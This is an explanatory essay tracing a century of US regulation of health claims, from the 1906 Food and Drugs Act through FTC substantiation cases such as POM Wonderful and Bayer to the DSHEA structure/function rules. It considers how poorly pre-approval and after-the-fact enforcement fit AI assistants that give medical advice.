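# Lessons from a century of regulating health claims for AI assistants that give medical advice

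## How did health claims come to be regulated?

A health claim is any statement, express or implied, that a product or an action benefits health. "Cures cancer" and "calcium builds strong bones" are both health claims. The US government has tried since 1906 to stop sellers from making health claims they cannot support. The two main agencies are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs, medical devices and the labels of foods and supplements, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. Congress built this system in pieces over about ninety years, often after a court had found a gap in an earlier law or a product had killed people. Many people now take medical questions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and how far the old rules can govern the answers depends a good deal on what each law was meant to do.

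### The label

Patent medicines were ready-made remedies that companies sold straight to the public, usually without saying what was in them. Members of Congress introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills between 1879 and 1906, according to the FDA's *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement*. A magazine series and a novel finally moved Congress to act. Samuel Hopkins Adams attacked the patent-medicine trade in "The Great American Fraud", a ten-part series that, as the FDA recounts, ran in *Collier's* from October 1905. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle*, a novel about the meat-packing industry. President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Food and Drugs Act on June 30, 1906.

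The Act regulated drugs through their labels. A seller did not need permission to put a drug on the market, but the label had to disclose any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine, and could not be "false or misleading in any particular". If it was, the drug was "misbranded", and the government could seize it, prosecute the seller, or both. The Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, the forerunner of the FDA, enforced the Act.

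Officials took those words to cover false promises of a cure, and for five years most sellers did not contest this reading. President Taft's *Message to the Congress Concerning the Pure Food and Drugs Act* (1911) reported that nearly 100 prosecutions on this charge had ended in guilty pleas and fines. One defendant then contested the charge. He had shipped "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer" out of Missouri in packages labeled "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act", and the indictment alleged that the contents were worthless and that he knew it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in his favor in *United States v. Johnson* (1911).

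Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted, for the sake of the case, that the labels were false or at least misleading. But he concluded that Congress had meant to punish only falsehoods about what was in the bottle, meaning its identity and possibly its strength, quality and purity. The Act's examples of misbranding (a wrong place of manufacture, an imitation, swapped contents, undisclosed morphine) all concern what the article is. The Act also punished innocent mistakes, which seemed fair for a seller who got his own ingredients wrong but harsh for one guilty only of "mistaken praise". Congress had left the finding of misbranding to chemists, which would have been an odd choice if the question was whether a medicine works. Holmes doubted that Congress wanted to set standards "in regions where opinions are far apart".

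Three justices dissented. Charles Evans Hughes, writing for them, went through the drafts of the bill and showed that the Senate had adopted narrower wording, about ingredients only, which Congress then widened to cover statements about the article itself. He conceded that a court should acquit whenever opinions could differ on a claim. But he argued that some claims of cure were "downright falsehoods and in no sense expressions of judgment", and that claims for a cancer remedy everyone agreed was worthless were among them. The government's lawyers had noted that courts regularly judge medical opinion in malpractice cases, where they hold a doctor to the skill of an average member of the profession.

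The drafting history seems to support Hughes, but Holmes's worry lasted. If a health claim is a forecast on which doctors disagree, somebody has to settle who decides when it is false, and the 1906 Act provided no good way to do that.

Three weeks after the decision, Taft wrote to Congress that more than 150 pending cases would have to be dismissed. He asked for a quick amendment, but conceded that a law against mere opinion would fail. In August 1912 the U.S. Congress (1912) passed the Sherley Amendment, which declared a drug misbranded if its label made a "false and fraudulent" statement about its curative effect. The word "and" meant that the government now had to prove that a seller who promised a cure intended to deceive, while it only had to show that a statement about ingredients was false or misleading. Hughes, this time writing for the Court, upheld the amendment on those terms in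 the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States* (1916).

Intent to defraud is hard to prove when a seller believes in his product or can appear to. Banbar, for example, was a worthless diabetes remedy that its maker offered as an alternative to insulin, then the only useful drug for the disease. According to the FDA's *80 Years of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018), the government showed in court that Banbar did nothing and disproved the maker's evidence that it worked, but still lost because it could not show intent to defraud. Even when the government won, it could achieve little. The agency acted against one gonorrhea "cure", Pabst's Okay Specific, 23 times between 1917 and 1934.

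### The advertisement

Sellers could also get around the 1906 Act much more simply, because it covered labels but not advertising. A company that lost a case could move the claim from the bottle to a newspaper, as the makers of Vapo-Cresolene, a coal-tar vapor for diphtheria and influenza, did. Lydia Pinkham's Vegetable Compound, a famous tonic for women, lost its label claims in 1915, and the company later revived them on the radio.

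In principle, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could regulate health claims in newspaper advertisements. Congress had created it in 1914 and told it to stop "unfair methods of competition". The Commission reasoned that a false advertisement takes customers away from honest sellers, and for some years this was enough to justify acting against such advertisements. That reasoning was tested in a case about Marmola, an "obesity cure" which, in the FTC's later description, consisted of a little dried thyroid and a lot of laxatives. The Commission ordered its maker, the Raladam company, to stop calling the product scientific, and to stop selling it as a remedy for obesity without a warning that it was unsafe except under medical direction.

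In *Federal Trade Commission v. Raladam Co* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the evidence supported the finding of danger. Justice George Sutherland wrote that the Commission's order would stand if the law required only that the public be protected from dangerous advertising. But the statute concerned competition, so the Commission had to show that the advertisements hurt a competitor or threatened to, and it had called no competitors as witnesses. It offered a list of other "anti-fat" products and a witness who had bought five of them in Chicago drugstores. Doctors had testified to the danger, but they did not count as competitors because they "follow a profession and not a trade". The Court recognized that this was strange, remarking that Congress would hardly set up an agency to protect "one knave from the unfair competition of another".

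The drug law did not cover Marmola either. The 1906 Act defined a drug by its use against disease, and officials at the time saw obesity more as a matter of looks than of illness. Because the FTC had to show harm to competitors, a thyroid preparation that could cause a racing heart stayed on sale. The FTC sued again in 1935, this time carefully documenting Raladam's competitors, and won in the Supreme Court in 1942.

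By then Congress had removed the problem with the Wheeler-Lea Act of March 1938 (U.S. Congress, *An Act To amend the Act creating the Federal Trade Commission*, 1938), which added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to what the FTC could stop. A consumer now had protection "in his own right", as a speaker put it in an FTC address (1962), whether or not any competitor had suffered. The Act also banned false advertisements for food, drugs, devices and cosmetics. An advertisement was false if it was "misleading in a material respect", which included leaving out facts about what the product might do to the user. The Commission could order a seller to stop without proving that he meant to deceive, whereas the government still had to prove intent for a false cure claim on a label.

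A company that published a false advertisement for the first time could face little more than an order to stop. The Commission issued a complaint, held a hearing at least thirty days later and, if it found a violation, ordered the company to cease. The company then had sixty days to challenge the order in court. It faced a civil penalty, of at most $5,000 per violation, only if it broke the order once it was final. Criminal penalties applied only if the product might injure health or the seller meant to defraud.

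### Proof before sale

The laws described so far let the government act only after people were already taking a product. In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, an untested liquid form of a new and effective anti-infective drug. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the death toll at 105 patients. Many were children. A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been stuck in Congress for five years. According to the FDA's *1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, the deaths led Congress to pass it, and Franklin Roosevelt signed it on June 25, 1938.

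The new law let the government act against false claims on drug labels without proving intent to defraud, which closed the loophole that had protected Banbar. It also brought medical devices and cosmetics under the FDA's authority. The bigger change was that companies now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The old law had let them sell drugs without knowing whether they were safe.

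Companies still had to prove only safety before selling a new drug. A harmless drug that did nothing could reach the market, and the government would have to challenge its label afterward. That changed in 1962 because of another disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA had never approved, caused severe deformities in thousands of newborns, mostly outside the United States. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of that year required proof that a drug was effective as well as safe, according to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, and required the agency to review the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938. This settled Holmes's question for drugs by having the FDA decide, based on evidence the seller must provide.

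Foods and supplements were regulated differently. When the FDA issued stricter rules for vitamins in 1973, the public reaction helped lead Congress to bar it in 1976 from limiting the potency of supplements. For a long time, though, the agency held that a food was legally a drug if its label promised a lower risk of disease. Then in 1984 Kellogg advertised a high-fiber cereal as helping to prevent cancer, with the National Cancer Institute's endorsement, and the FDA did not stop it. Congress responded in 1990 with the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Food and Dietary Supplement Labeling Claims* (2025) explains that the act allowed a food label to link a nutrient to a disease, but only if the FDA had approved the claim by regulation. Labeling law calls this approved type a "health claim," though "authorized health claim" is clearer.

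In 1994, Congress passed the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act (DSHEA), which treats supplements as food and lets most of them go on sale without FDA approval. Their labels can also describe effects on the normal working of the body without prior approval, but not effects on disease. The market grew from about 4,000 products in 1994 to as many as 80,000, according to *What Should Dietary Supplement Oversight Look Like in the US?* (Richardson, Akkas and Cadwallader, 2022). To remove a supplement for safety reasons, the FDA has to prove that it is unsafe, which took seven years for ephedra, a stimulant that raises the risk of stroke.

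Not everyone blames the statute. Antonio, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Common questions and misconceptions about dietary supplements and the industry*, argue that the FDA has ample authority and mostly fails to use it. At least one of them works for a supplement maker, which is a reason for some caution, but the argument has some merit. Richardson and colleagues themselves put the budget of the responsible FDA office at about $10.8 million, for an industry worth over $40 billion. Still, seven years for a single ingredient suggests that the burden of proof matters even when the agency does act.

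### Who polices what, and when

The FDA regulates a health claim on a package, where it counts as labeling, while the FTC regulates the same claim in a magazine, where it counts as advertising. The subject did not require this split. A 1935 Senate bill would have extended the food and drug law to false advertising (Library of Congress, 2021), and the owners of Lydia Pinkham's were among those who fought hardest to keep advertising away from the FDA. Congress instead gave authority over advertising to the FTC, and defined a false advertisement as one "other than labeling".

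The FTC and FDA have managed the boundary between their jurisdictions by agreement since 1954. Their 1971 *Memorandum of Understanding* gives the FDA primary responsibility for labeling and the FTC primary responsibility for advertising, except for prescription drug advertising, which Congress had moved to the FDA in 1962. Both agencies proceed against the same company only in "highly unusual situations". Some material, such as a leaflet, can be either labeling or advertising depending on how the seller distributes it. In those cases, the agreement mostly directs the two staffs to consult each other. However, the FTC staff's 2022 *Health Products Compliance Guidance* points out that the agreement does not stop the Commission from acting against a deceptive label.

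The FDA and the FTC differ more in when they act than in what they regulate. Before a company can sell a new drug, it must submit laboratory studies, clinical trials and a proposed label to the FDA, which must find the drug safe and effective and accept the label's wording. The FTC does not approve advertisements in advance but punishes violations afterwards. Sellers are supposed to have adequate evidence before they make a claim, but no official reviews that evidence unless the FTC opens a case. The FDA also polices most supplement labels after the fact.

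Requiring approval before sale puts the burden on the seller when a product's effects are unknown, and it can prevent the first death. It is also slow and expensive, and it requires something fixed to approve, such as one formula and one label. Companies filed about 13,000 new drug applications between 1938 and 1962, a large but finite number to review. Punishing sellers afterwards avoids this queue and can in principle reach any claim in any medium. However, the claim has already had its effect by the time anyone objects, and the agency must find it, choose it out of thousands and prove the case.

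Neither method suits AI assistants well. These are conversational products built on large language models, which are programs that have learned to compose text by training on huge amounts of it. Some assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general, and others are built specifically for health. An assistant composes a new answer each time someone asks about a rash or a missed dose, so two people with much the same question get different wording and perhaps different advice. Nobody at the company writes the answer, and normally nobody there reads it before the user does. The FDA therefore has no fixed text to approve, and a popular assistant composes more answers in an hour than the FDA received drug applications in those 24 years. Punishment afterwards is difficult for a different reason. The advertising provisions of 1938 cover statements likely to induce someone to buy a food,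 drug, device or cosmetic, but an assistant that tells a user to wait a week before seeing a doctor may not be selling anything in that answer, even if its maker charges for a subscription. The same Act spared publishers and broadcasters from its criminal penalties for carrying someone else's false advertisement if they were willing to name the advertiser to the FTC, but a generated answer may have no advertiser to name.

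## How much evidence must stand behind a health claim?

The FTC regulates health advertising by requiring sellers to have evidence before they make a claim. Since the early 1970s, the FTC and the courts have worked out how to decide what an advertisement claims and what evidence each claim needs. FTC staff now expect randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, for most health claims. Companies that sell supplements and similar products dispute whether the law lets the FTC ask for that much evidence.

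### Finding the claims

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. An advertisement is deceptive if something it states or leaves out is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The seller's intent has not mattered since 1938.

The first step is therefore to work out what the advertisement claims. Under the FTC staff's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, the 2022 manual mentioned earlier, this depends on the net impression, which is what a reasonable consumer takes the whole advertisement to say, including the product's name, pictures and charts. In one invented example, a supplement called "Cold Away" is said to boost the immune system to keep the nose and throat healthy in winter, and the advertisement shows people sneezing. It never mentions preventing colds, but readers will understand that the product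 prevents them, so the seller needs evidence that it does. If an advertisement has several reasonable readings, the seller must be able to support each one.

The FTC counts a reading of an advertisement if at least "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers would take it that way, even if another reading is more common. It often decides this by looking at the advertisement, without a survey.

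In another example from the guidance, a magazine advertisement promises that wearing nasal strips every night will reduce the sound of snoring. The claim is true, and the seller has good evidence for it. But snoring is a primary symptom of sleep apnea, a potentially life-threatening disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and the seller has no evidence that the strips treat apnea. A reader who snores may conclude that the strips treat the cause of the snoring. FTC staff would consider the advertisement deceptive unless it adequately discloses that the strips are not intended to treat sleep apnea.

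King & Spalding's *It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements Anymore* interprets this example as finding an implied claim to treat apnea. The example could also involve an omission, since the law counts silence about important facts as misleading. Either way, the seller has to correct what readers would otherwise believe.

The next question is whether the claim is material, which is rarely in doubt for health claims. The misunderstanding here is highly material because someone with undiagnosed apnea might well buy strips instead of seeing a doctor.

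### Why the seller needs the evidence first

Normally the party who accuses someone of a falsehood has to prove it. The FTC changed this for advertising in its 1972 *Pfizer* decision, which concerned a sunburn remedy, by holding that a seller needs a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before making it. Its reasoning was partly economic. A manufacturer can test a product once, whereas customers would each have to test it separately, and most can't. Simply using a product is often a poor test, because people who take a pill for a cold, for example, will usually get better whether or not the pill works.

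The FTC later added that a factual claim implies that the speaker has grounds for it. On this view, a seller who has no evidence misleads customers into thinking there is some, even if the product turns out to work. This reasoning lets the agency treat unsupported claims as deceptive, and much of the current litigation is about whether the reasoning is legitimate.

How much evidence a claim needs to have a reasonable basis depends on six factors from *Pfizer*. Applying them one by one to the nasal strips shows how two claims in one advertisement can need very different support, though FTC staff do not do this themselves.

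| *Pfizer* factor | Stated claim: less noise | Implied claim: treats sleep apnea |
|---|---|---|
| Type of product | Health product, so a fairly high standard | The same |
| Type of claim | Someone else in the room can check it | The user cannot check it without medical tests |
| Benefit of a truthful claim | Quieter nights | An easy treatment for a dangerous disorder |
| Ease of getting evidence | Fairly easy, by recording sound | Harder, because researchers must measure breathing overnight |
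| Consequences of a false claim | The buyer wastes some money | A serious disorder may go untreated |
| What experts would require | A controlled comparison of noise | A controlled trial using an accepted measure of apnea |

The fourth factor, unlike most of the others, can justify requiring less evidence. FTC staff weigh the cost of research together with the value of the information, so that the expense of a study does not keep a useful, true claim off the market, but they do not accept high cost as an excuse for having no evidence.

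The strip seller has enough evidence for the claim it stated but not for the one it implied. Instead of running an apnea trial, it can disclaim the implied claim, as long as people notice the disclaimer. FTC staff consider fine print at the bottom of the page inadequate, but they think a statement right beside the snoring claim, in type of the same size, is much more likely to work.

### Claiming that tests prove it

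A seller can claim that a product works, or that tests have shown that it works. American lawyers call the first an efficacy claim and the second an establishment claim. Judge Srinivasan explained the difference for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015). The evidence needed for an efficacy claim depends on the six factors, while the evidence needed for an establishment claim depends mostly on the seller's own words. An advertiser who cites a particular kind of study must have a study of that kind. One who calls a product "medically proven", or implies it with charts and white coats, must have enough evidence to satisfy scientists in the field.

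POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice and supplements, made both kinds of claim. Together with its owners and a sister company, it had spent more than $35 million on over a hundred studies, but it did not report them properly.

POM's heart claims drew on a small study in which ten patients with narrowed neck arteries drank pomegranate juice for a year and nine did not. A measure of plaque in the arteries fell by up to 30% in the first group and rose by 9% in the second. Two larger trials, with 73 and 289 people, then randomly assigned patients to juice or a placebo drink, and neither found a significant difference. Both had finished by 2006, but POM was still advertising the 30% figure in a national campaign in 2008 and 2009 without mentioning either trial.

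POM's other evidence had similar problems. A prostate cancer study of 46 men found that a marker of tumor growth was rising more slowly, but it had no comparison group, and all the men had already had surgery or radiation, which commonly slows the marker by itself. A study of erectile dysfunction used two questionnaires. On the established one, a difference as large as the one observed would turn up by chance almost three times in four (p = 0.72). POM publicized only the result from the other, a single unvalidated question, and that result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.058).

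The FTC found 36 of POM's advertisements and promotional items deceptive, and concluded that 34 of them implied clinical proof. Words such as "promising" and "preliminary" did not help the company, because readers take them as praise. The FTC then ordered POM to make no disease claim for any food, drug or supplement unless the claim was supported by at least two randomized controlled trials.

Srinivasan and his colleagues upheld the finding of deception and agreed that POM needed at least one such trial for a disease claim, but they rejected the requirement of two on free-speech grounds. The court reasoned that each additional trial adds certainty, so the wish for more certainty cannot justify requiring a particular number. Even if one large, flawless trial had convinced every expert that a supplement prevented a disease, the order would have barred the company from saying so without a misleading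 disclaimer. The FTC's own experts had testified that the heart claims needed two trials but that one could be enough for the other claims.

POM also complained that trials cost too much. The court answered that POM needed them because of the claims it had chosen to make. A seller with weaker evidence can make a weaker claim if it effectively discloses the limits of that evidence. Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported the FTC in the case, likewise argued that the agency's approach leaves companies room to rely on developing science.

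The decision strongly supports requiring trials for disease claims, but offers little basis for requiring them for other claims. The Commission had expressly declined to decide what evidence more general health or nutrition claims need, and the part of its order that covered those claims did not mention trials.

### From a flexible standard to a default

The general standard for health claims is "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The FTC's 1998 guide for supplement advertising defined this as tests, studies or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the area, produced and evaluated objectively by qualified people using methods the profession accepts as reliable. What meets the standard therefore depends on the relevant science. FTC staff called the standard "flexible" in the guide and wrote that there was no fixed formula for the number or type of studies. They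 regarded controlled human trials as the best evidence but would also consider animal and laboratory studies, particularly where experts accepted them as substitutes.

The 2022 guidance replaced that guide and extended its coverage from supplements to all health-related products, including apps. In its announcement, the FTC said the new guidance puts more emphasis on its expectation of high-quality randomized trials "as a general rule". The new definition drops the phrase about other evidence based on professional expertise and requires the people who conduct and evaluate the research to be experts in the particular disease, condition or bodily function.

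Under the FTC staff's new guidance, animal and laboratory studies can support a human trial but cannot replace it. Neither customers' experiences nor a doctor's observations of patients are ever sufficient. The FTC makes an exception for good observational studies, which compare people who already behave differently, if experts consider them an adequate substitute for a trial and a trial is not feasible. The guidance's example is a supplement for maintaining vision into old age. Two large studies link the ingredient to better sight after 70, biologists have a plausible explanation, and a trial would take at least ten years. If nothing contradicts that evidence and experts generally accept it, the seller may make the claim.

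A weak or irrelevant trial is also not enough. In one example from the guidance, the maker of a brain-stimulation device for depression measured eight outcomes and found an improvement in one. If the device did nothing and the eight measures were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about one in three. A company that reports only the successful measure has therefore shown very little. In another example, a study finds that software improves scores on laboratory tests of working memory, which is used to hold numbers in mind for a moment. The study does not support the advertisement, which shows a man looking for his keys, because that involves a different kind of memory.

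FTC staff also warn advertisers not to rely on the recommendations of medical organizations. These reflect a judgment on the best evidence available, which may fall well short of showing cause and effect. Similarly, one of the FTC's experts in the POM case had recommended diets and exercise without randomized trials to support the advice, but he did not think this amounted to saying that a causal link had been established.

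Doctors often have to recommend something before anyone has run a good trial, and doing nothing is a choice too, so much ordinary medical advice lacks that evidence. If regulators held every answer from an AI assistant to the standard for advertising a supplement, much sound advice would fail. That standard suits someone who wants to sell a particular product and could choose to make no health claim.

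### Does the law require trials?

The court case that best supports the industry's view came eight months after POM and concerned Phillips' Colon Health, a supplement of live bacteria. Bayer advertised that the supplement "helps defend against" occasional constipation, diarrhea, gas and bloating. In a 2007 settlement over its vitamin advertising, the company had promised to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for all its supplement claims. The government asked a federal court in New Jersey to hold Bayer in contempt for breaking that promise.

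Bayer produced nearly 100 scientific articles as evidence, including randomized trials of the same species of bacteria as its product, though most of those trials did not test the product itself. The government's main witness, a professor of gastroenterology, testified that the claims required a trial meeting eight conditions, including that it test the exact product in the people Bayer marketed it to. He knew of no dietary supplement with such a study. He was not an expert in these bacteria, and the government had not given him the FTC's guide. Two experts for Bayer testified that specialists would not require such a trial for these claims.

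Judge Linares ruled for the company in *United States of America v. Bayer Corporation* (2015). The government had required randomized trials in settlements with other companies but not in Bayer's, so he held that it could not add the requirement later through an expert. He also found that the expert had not shown what specialists in the field require. He relied on *FTC v. QT*, a 2008 appeals court decision about a pain-relief bracelet, which stated that placebo-controlled, double-blind testing "is not a legal requirement for consumer products". The appeals court still ruled against the bracelet's seller because its tests were "bunk".

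Because this was a contempt case, the government needed clear and convincing evidence, and Bayer was entitled to fair warning of what the settlement required. The ruling therefore does not establish that the FTC would lose an ordinary case over the same advertisements. But it exposes a weakness in the standard. If the required evidence is whatever experts in the field would accept, the requirement depends heavily on which field is chosen. A gastroenterologist may want a trial of the product, while a specialist in probiotics may accept trials of related bacteria.

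Parts of the FTC's 2022 guidance seem to be a response to Bayer. Under the guidance, the FTC will rely primarily on experts in the health condition and may also consult experts in the ingredient. In one example, the seller of a probiotic drink wants to use trials of a different bacterial strain, and FTC staff caution that the results may not apply to the drink.

Lawyers who advise the industry objected that the FTC was trying to get through guidance what it had failed to get in court. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* points out that the word "flexible" has disappeared, and argues that only trials will now suffice as evidence, even for what the FDA classes as structure/function claims. A commentary on JD Supra says that prevailing case law has never supported so rigid a position. Claudia Lewis, a food and drug lawyer, suggested in HBW Insight's *Does FTC Health Ads Guide Read Like Rulemaking* that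 a change this large perhaps called for a formal rule, which the FTC would have had to propose publicly first.

FTC staff replied in 2023 that not every claim needs a trial. The guidance partly supports them. It generally expects trials but would allow the vision supplement's claim without one, so Kelley Drye's "only" is too strong. The firm's points about the change in tone and about milder claims are more convincing. Experts will probably tell a court that a claim to treat heart disease needs a trial, as the guidance assumes by default. They are much less certain to say so about a claim for occasional bloating, and neither POM nor Bayer supports treating the two alike.

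The guidance does not have the force of law, according to its preface, but a company that ignores it takes a risk. In April 2023 the FTC warned roughly 670 companies that unsupported claims could bring large civil penalties, according to WholeFoods Magazine's *Citizen Petition Urges FTC to Immediately Withdraw Notice of Penalty Offenses*.

### The standard in 2026

Xlear, a Utah company that makes nasal sprays, brought a more basic challenge. The government sued it in 2021 for advertising a spray against COVID-19 without adequate evidence, then permanently dropped the case in March 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Hygiene Product Company Sues FTC Over Health Claim Requirements* (2025) reports that Xlear sued the FTC that June, arguing that the law forbids deceptive claims but not claims the agency merely considers unsubstantiated. Xlear also relied on *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision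 that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

That month Xlear joined two other groups in asking the FTC to change its rules. Alliance for Natural Health USA's *Petition for Issuance of Orders Limiting FTC Enforcement Discretion* (2025) argues that the government should have to prove a health claim deceptive, instead of making the seller prove it true. The petitioners want the FTC to have scientific evidence against a claim before it opens an investigation. They also want it to have surveys showing that most consumers, rather than just a significant minority, understood the advertisement as alleged.

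The textual argument has some force, since the relevant sections of the statute prohibit deception and do not mention substantiation. The FTC has to derive the substantiation requirement from the idea that a claim implies grounds for it. That idea is fairly convincing for health products, because few people would buy a COVID-19 spray if they knew that nobody had checked whether it worked. The petitioners' rule would also let a seller protect a claim by never running a study, since the government has no evidence that a product fails when nobody has tested it.

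No court has settled the question. A federal judge in Utah dismissed Xlear's suit on July 27, 2026 (*challenge to FTC's substantiation requirement isn't yet ripe*, 2026). *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed* (Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports that he found the dispute premature because the FTC had no case pending against the company and the guidance did not compel it to do anything. He did not rule on what the statute means. The guidance therefore still stands, and Gordon and colleagues, who advise advertisers, tell them to keep following it. They expect the *Loper Bright* argument to return as a defense when the FTC sues another company.

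The FTC has meanwhile kept enforcing the standard. In July 2026 it finalized an order requiring TruHeight, a company that sold supplements it claimed would make children and teenagers taller, to pay $750,000 (Stern, 2026, *FTC finalizes TruHeight order over supplement growth claims*). As in earlier cases, the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate scientific evidence for its advertising.

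## What separates a structure/function claim from a disease claim?

The FTC judges a supplement advertisement largely by the evidence behind it. The FDA regulates the label, where much depends on whether the claim is about a disease. A structure/function claim describes an effect on the normal structure or working of the body, such as "calcium builds strong bones". A disease claim is a statement that a product diagnoses, treats, cures, mitigates or prevents a disease. A seller can print a structure/function claim on a supplement without prior approval. A disease claim makes the supplement a drug under US law, and selling a new drug without FDA approval is illegal. The one exception is an authorized health claim, a category Congress created in 1990.

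### What the 1994 law allows

American law defines a drug as anything intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or anything other than food intended to affect the structure or function of the body. Before 1994, a claim about the body's structure or function could therefore turn a supplement into a drug, unless the effect came from the product's value as food. DSHEA, the supplement law passed that year, removed this risk but left the disease definition unchanged.

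Under DSHEA, a label can describe how an ingredient affects the body's structure or function, or the documented mechanism by which it maintains them. It can also claim a benefit to general well-being. It can mention a disease caused by a nutrient deficiency, such as scurvy from lack of vitamin C, if it discloses how common that disease is in the United States.

In return, the seller has three duties. Before making the claim, it must have substantiation, meaning evidence that the claim is truthful and not misleading. It must notify the FDA of the claim within 30 days of first marketing the product with it. It must also print a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the statement and that the product is not meant to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent disease.

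No official has to review the evidence for a structure/function claim. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Dietary Supplements* (2012), a study by the internal watchdog of the FDA's parent department, explains that the FDA can ask a seller for its evidence but cannot require the seller to provide it. If the agency challenges a claim in court, it has to prove that the claim is false or misleading.

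### The rule of January 2000

DSHEA did not explain how to tell the two kinds of claim apart. The FDA proposed criteria in 1998 and received more than 235,000 submissions, most of them form letters. Almost all the companies and private citizens who wrote in objected that the proposal would restrict too many claims. Most groups of health professionals supported it or wanted it stricter. The FDA conceded several points to the industry in the final version, *Regulations on Statements Made for Dietary Supplements* (2000), which added the criteria to section 101.93 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

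To write the rule, the FDA had to define disease. Its 1998 proposal would have included any deviation from normal structure or function that had characteristic signs or symptoms. One critic complained that this made wrinkles and gray hair diseases. The FDA went back to a definition from 1993, under which a disease is damage to a part of the body "such that it does not function properly", or a state of health that leads to this, such as high blood pressure. Doctors had warned that depression and many other psychiatric illnesses involve no visible damage. The FDA replied that it would treat a failure to function properly as indirect evidence of damage.

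The rule then lists ten criteria, and a statement that meets any of them, openly or by implication, is a disease claim. The table gives paired examples for nine of the criteria, taken from the rule and the FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide on Structure/Function Claims* (2002). The tenth covers any statement that "otherwise suggests" an effect on disease.

| It is a disease claim if the product supposedly… | Structure/function claim | Disease claim |
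|---|---|---|
| 1. affects a specific disease or class of diseases | "for relief of occasional constipation" | relief of chronic constipation |
| 2. affects the characteristic signs or symptoms of a disease | "helps support cartilage and joint function" | "reduces joint pain" (arthritis) |
| 3. affects an abnormal condition that comes with a natural state such as aging, if the condition is uncommon or can do serious harm | help with mild memory problems of aging | help with Alzheimer's disease |
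| 4. affects a disease, as implied by its name, ingredients, citations or pictures, or by the word "disease" | the name "HeartTabs", beside a claim about healthy circulation | the name "CarpalHealth" (carpal tunnel syndrome) |
| 5. belongs to a class of products for treating disease | "energizer" | "antidepressant" |
| 6. replaces a treatment for a disease | "use as part of your weight loss plan" | "Herbal Prozac" |
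| 7. adds to a treatment for a disease | helps maintain a healthy blood sugar level | the same, "when taking insulin" |
| 8. plays a part in the body's response to disease | "supports the immune system" | "supports the body's antiviral capabilities" |
| 9. relieves side effects of a treatment, if they are diseases themselves | "helps maintain intestinal flora" | the same, for people taking antibiotics |

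### The disputed cases

The largest dispute was over implied claims. Many companies wanted to be allowed to make any truthful claim that did not name a disease. They pointed out that DSHEA forbids a label to "claim" to treat a disease but does not mention implied claims, and they argued that the disclaimer would prevent misunderstanding.

The FDA answered that a seller can describe almost any disease without naming it. "Relieves crushing chest pain" refers to angina or a heart attack, and "prevents bone fragility in post-menopausal women" refers to osteoporosis. If Congress had wanted labels to show consumers which supplements treat which diseases, it would hardly have limited sellers to hints. The FDA also doubted that the disclaimer would help. A statement that a product is not intended to prevent disease would contradict a claim on the same label that it prevents fractures from bone loss,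 and readers would probably learn to ignore the disclaimer.

This reasoning is convincing, but it may also count against some of the claims that the FDA allowed. If the difference between naming osteoporosis and describing it means little to consumers, the difference between claiming to prevent heart disease and claiming to support the heart may also mean little to them.

Cholesterol was the hardest case. "Lowers cholesterol" is a disease claim under the second criterion, however the seller qualifies it, because high cholesterol is a sign of disease and people associate lowering it with preventing heart attacks. But a seller can claim that a product helps maintain cholesterol levels "that are already within the normal range". The FDA reasoned that normal cholesterol is not a sign of disease and that the body needs it to build cell membranes, hormones and bile. It rejected the shorter phrase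 "healthy cholesterol" because many people use that for HDL, a type thought to be beneficial. A trade association had asked, "What is a healthy cholesterol level, but a lower cholesterol level?" Others commented that people would be taking the same pill for the same reason under either wording.

The FDA also had a practical reason, which was that drugs that lower cholesterol had been shown to save lives, so a person with high cholesterol who relied on an unproven supplement could miss out on an effective treatment. Someone whose cholesterol is already normal runs much less risk. The distinction makes sense if shoppers know their cholesterol level and read the label closely, which seems a lot to expect of them.

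The word "maintain" does not always make a claim acceptable. "Helps to maintain normal urine flow in men over 50 years old" is a disease claim. Urine flow normally declines at that age, usually because of an enlarged prostate, so keeping it steady would be an improvement. A seller can promise to maintain healthy lung function, but not to maintain healthy lungs in smokers, because the second claim implies protection against lung cancer and chronic lung disease.

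The FDA conceded the most on the third criterion. The proposal had treated hot flashes and premenstrual syndrome as diseases because people recognize them as abnormal. Many commenters objected that such common experiences are neither abnormal nor diseases. Under the final rule, a condition that comes with a natural stage of life is not a disease if it is common and does no significant or permanent harm. "Common" usually means affecting more than half the people who go through that stage. The rule therefore permits claims about hot flashes, wrinkles, hair loss and mild acne, but not about osteoporosis, glaucoma or scarring cystic acne. As issued, it also permitted claims about ordinary morning sickness, but not about toxemia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The FDA's 2002 guide gives aging, menopause and the menstrual cycle as examples of natural states and does not mention pregnancy.

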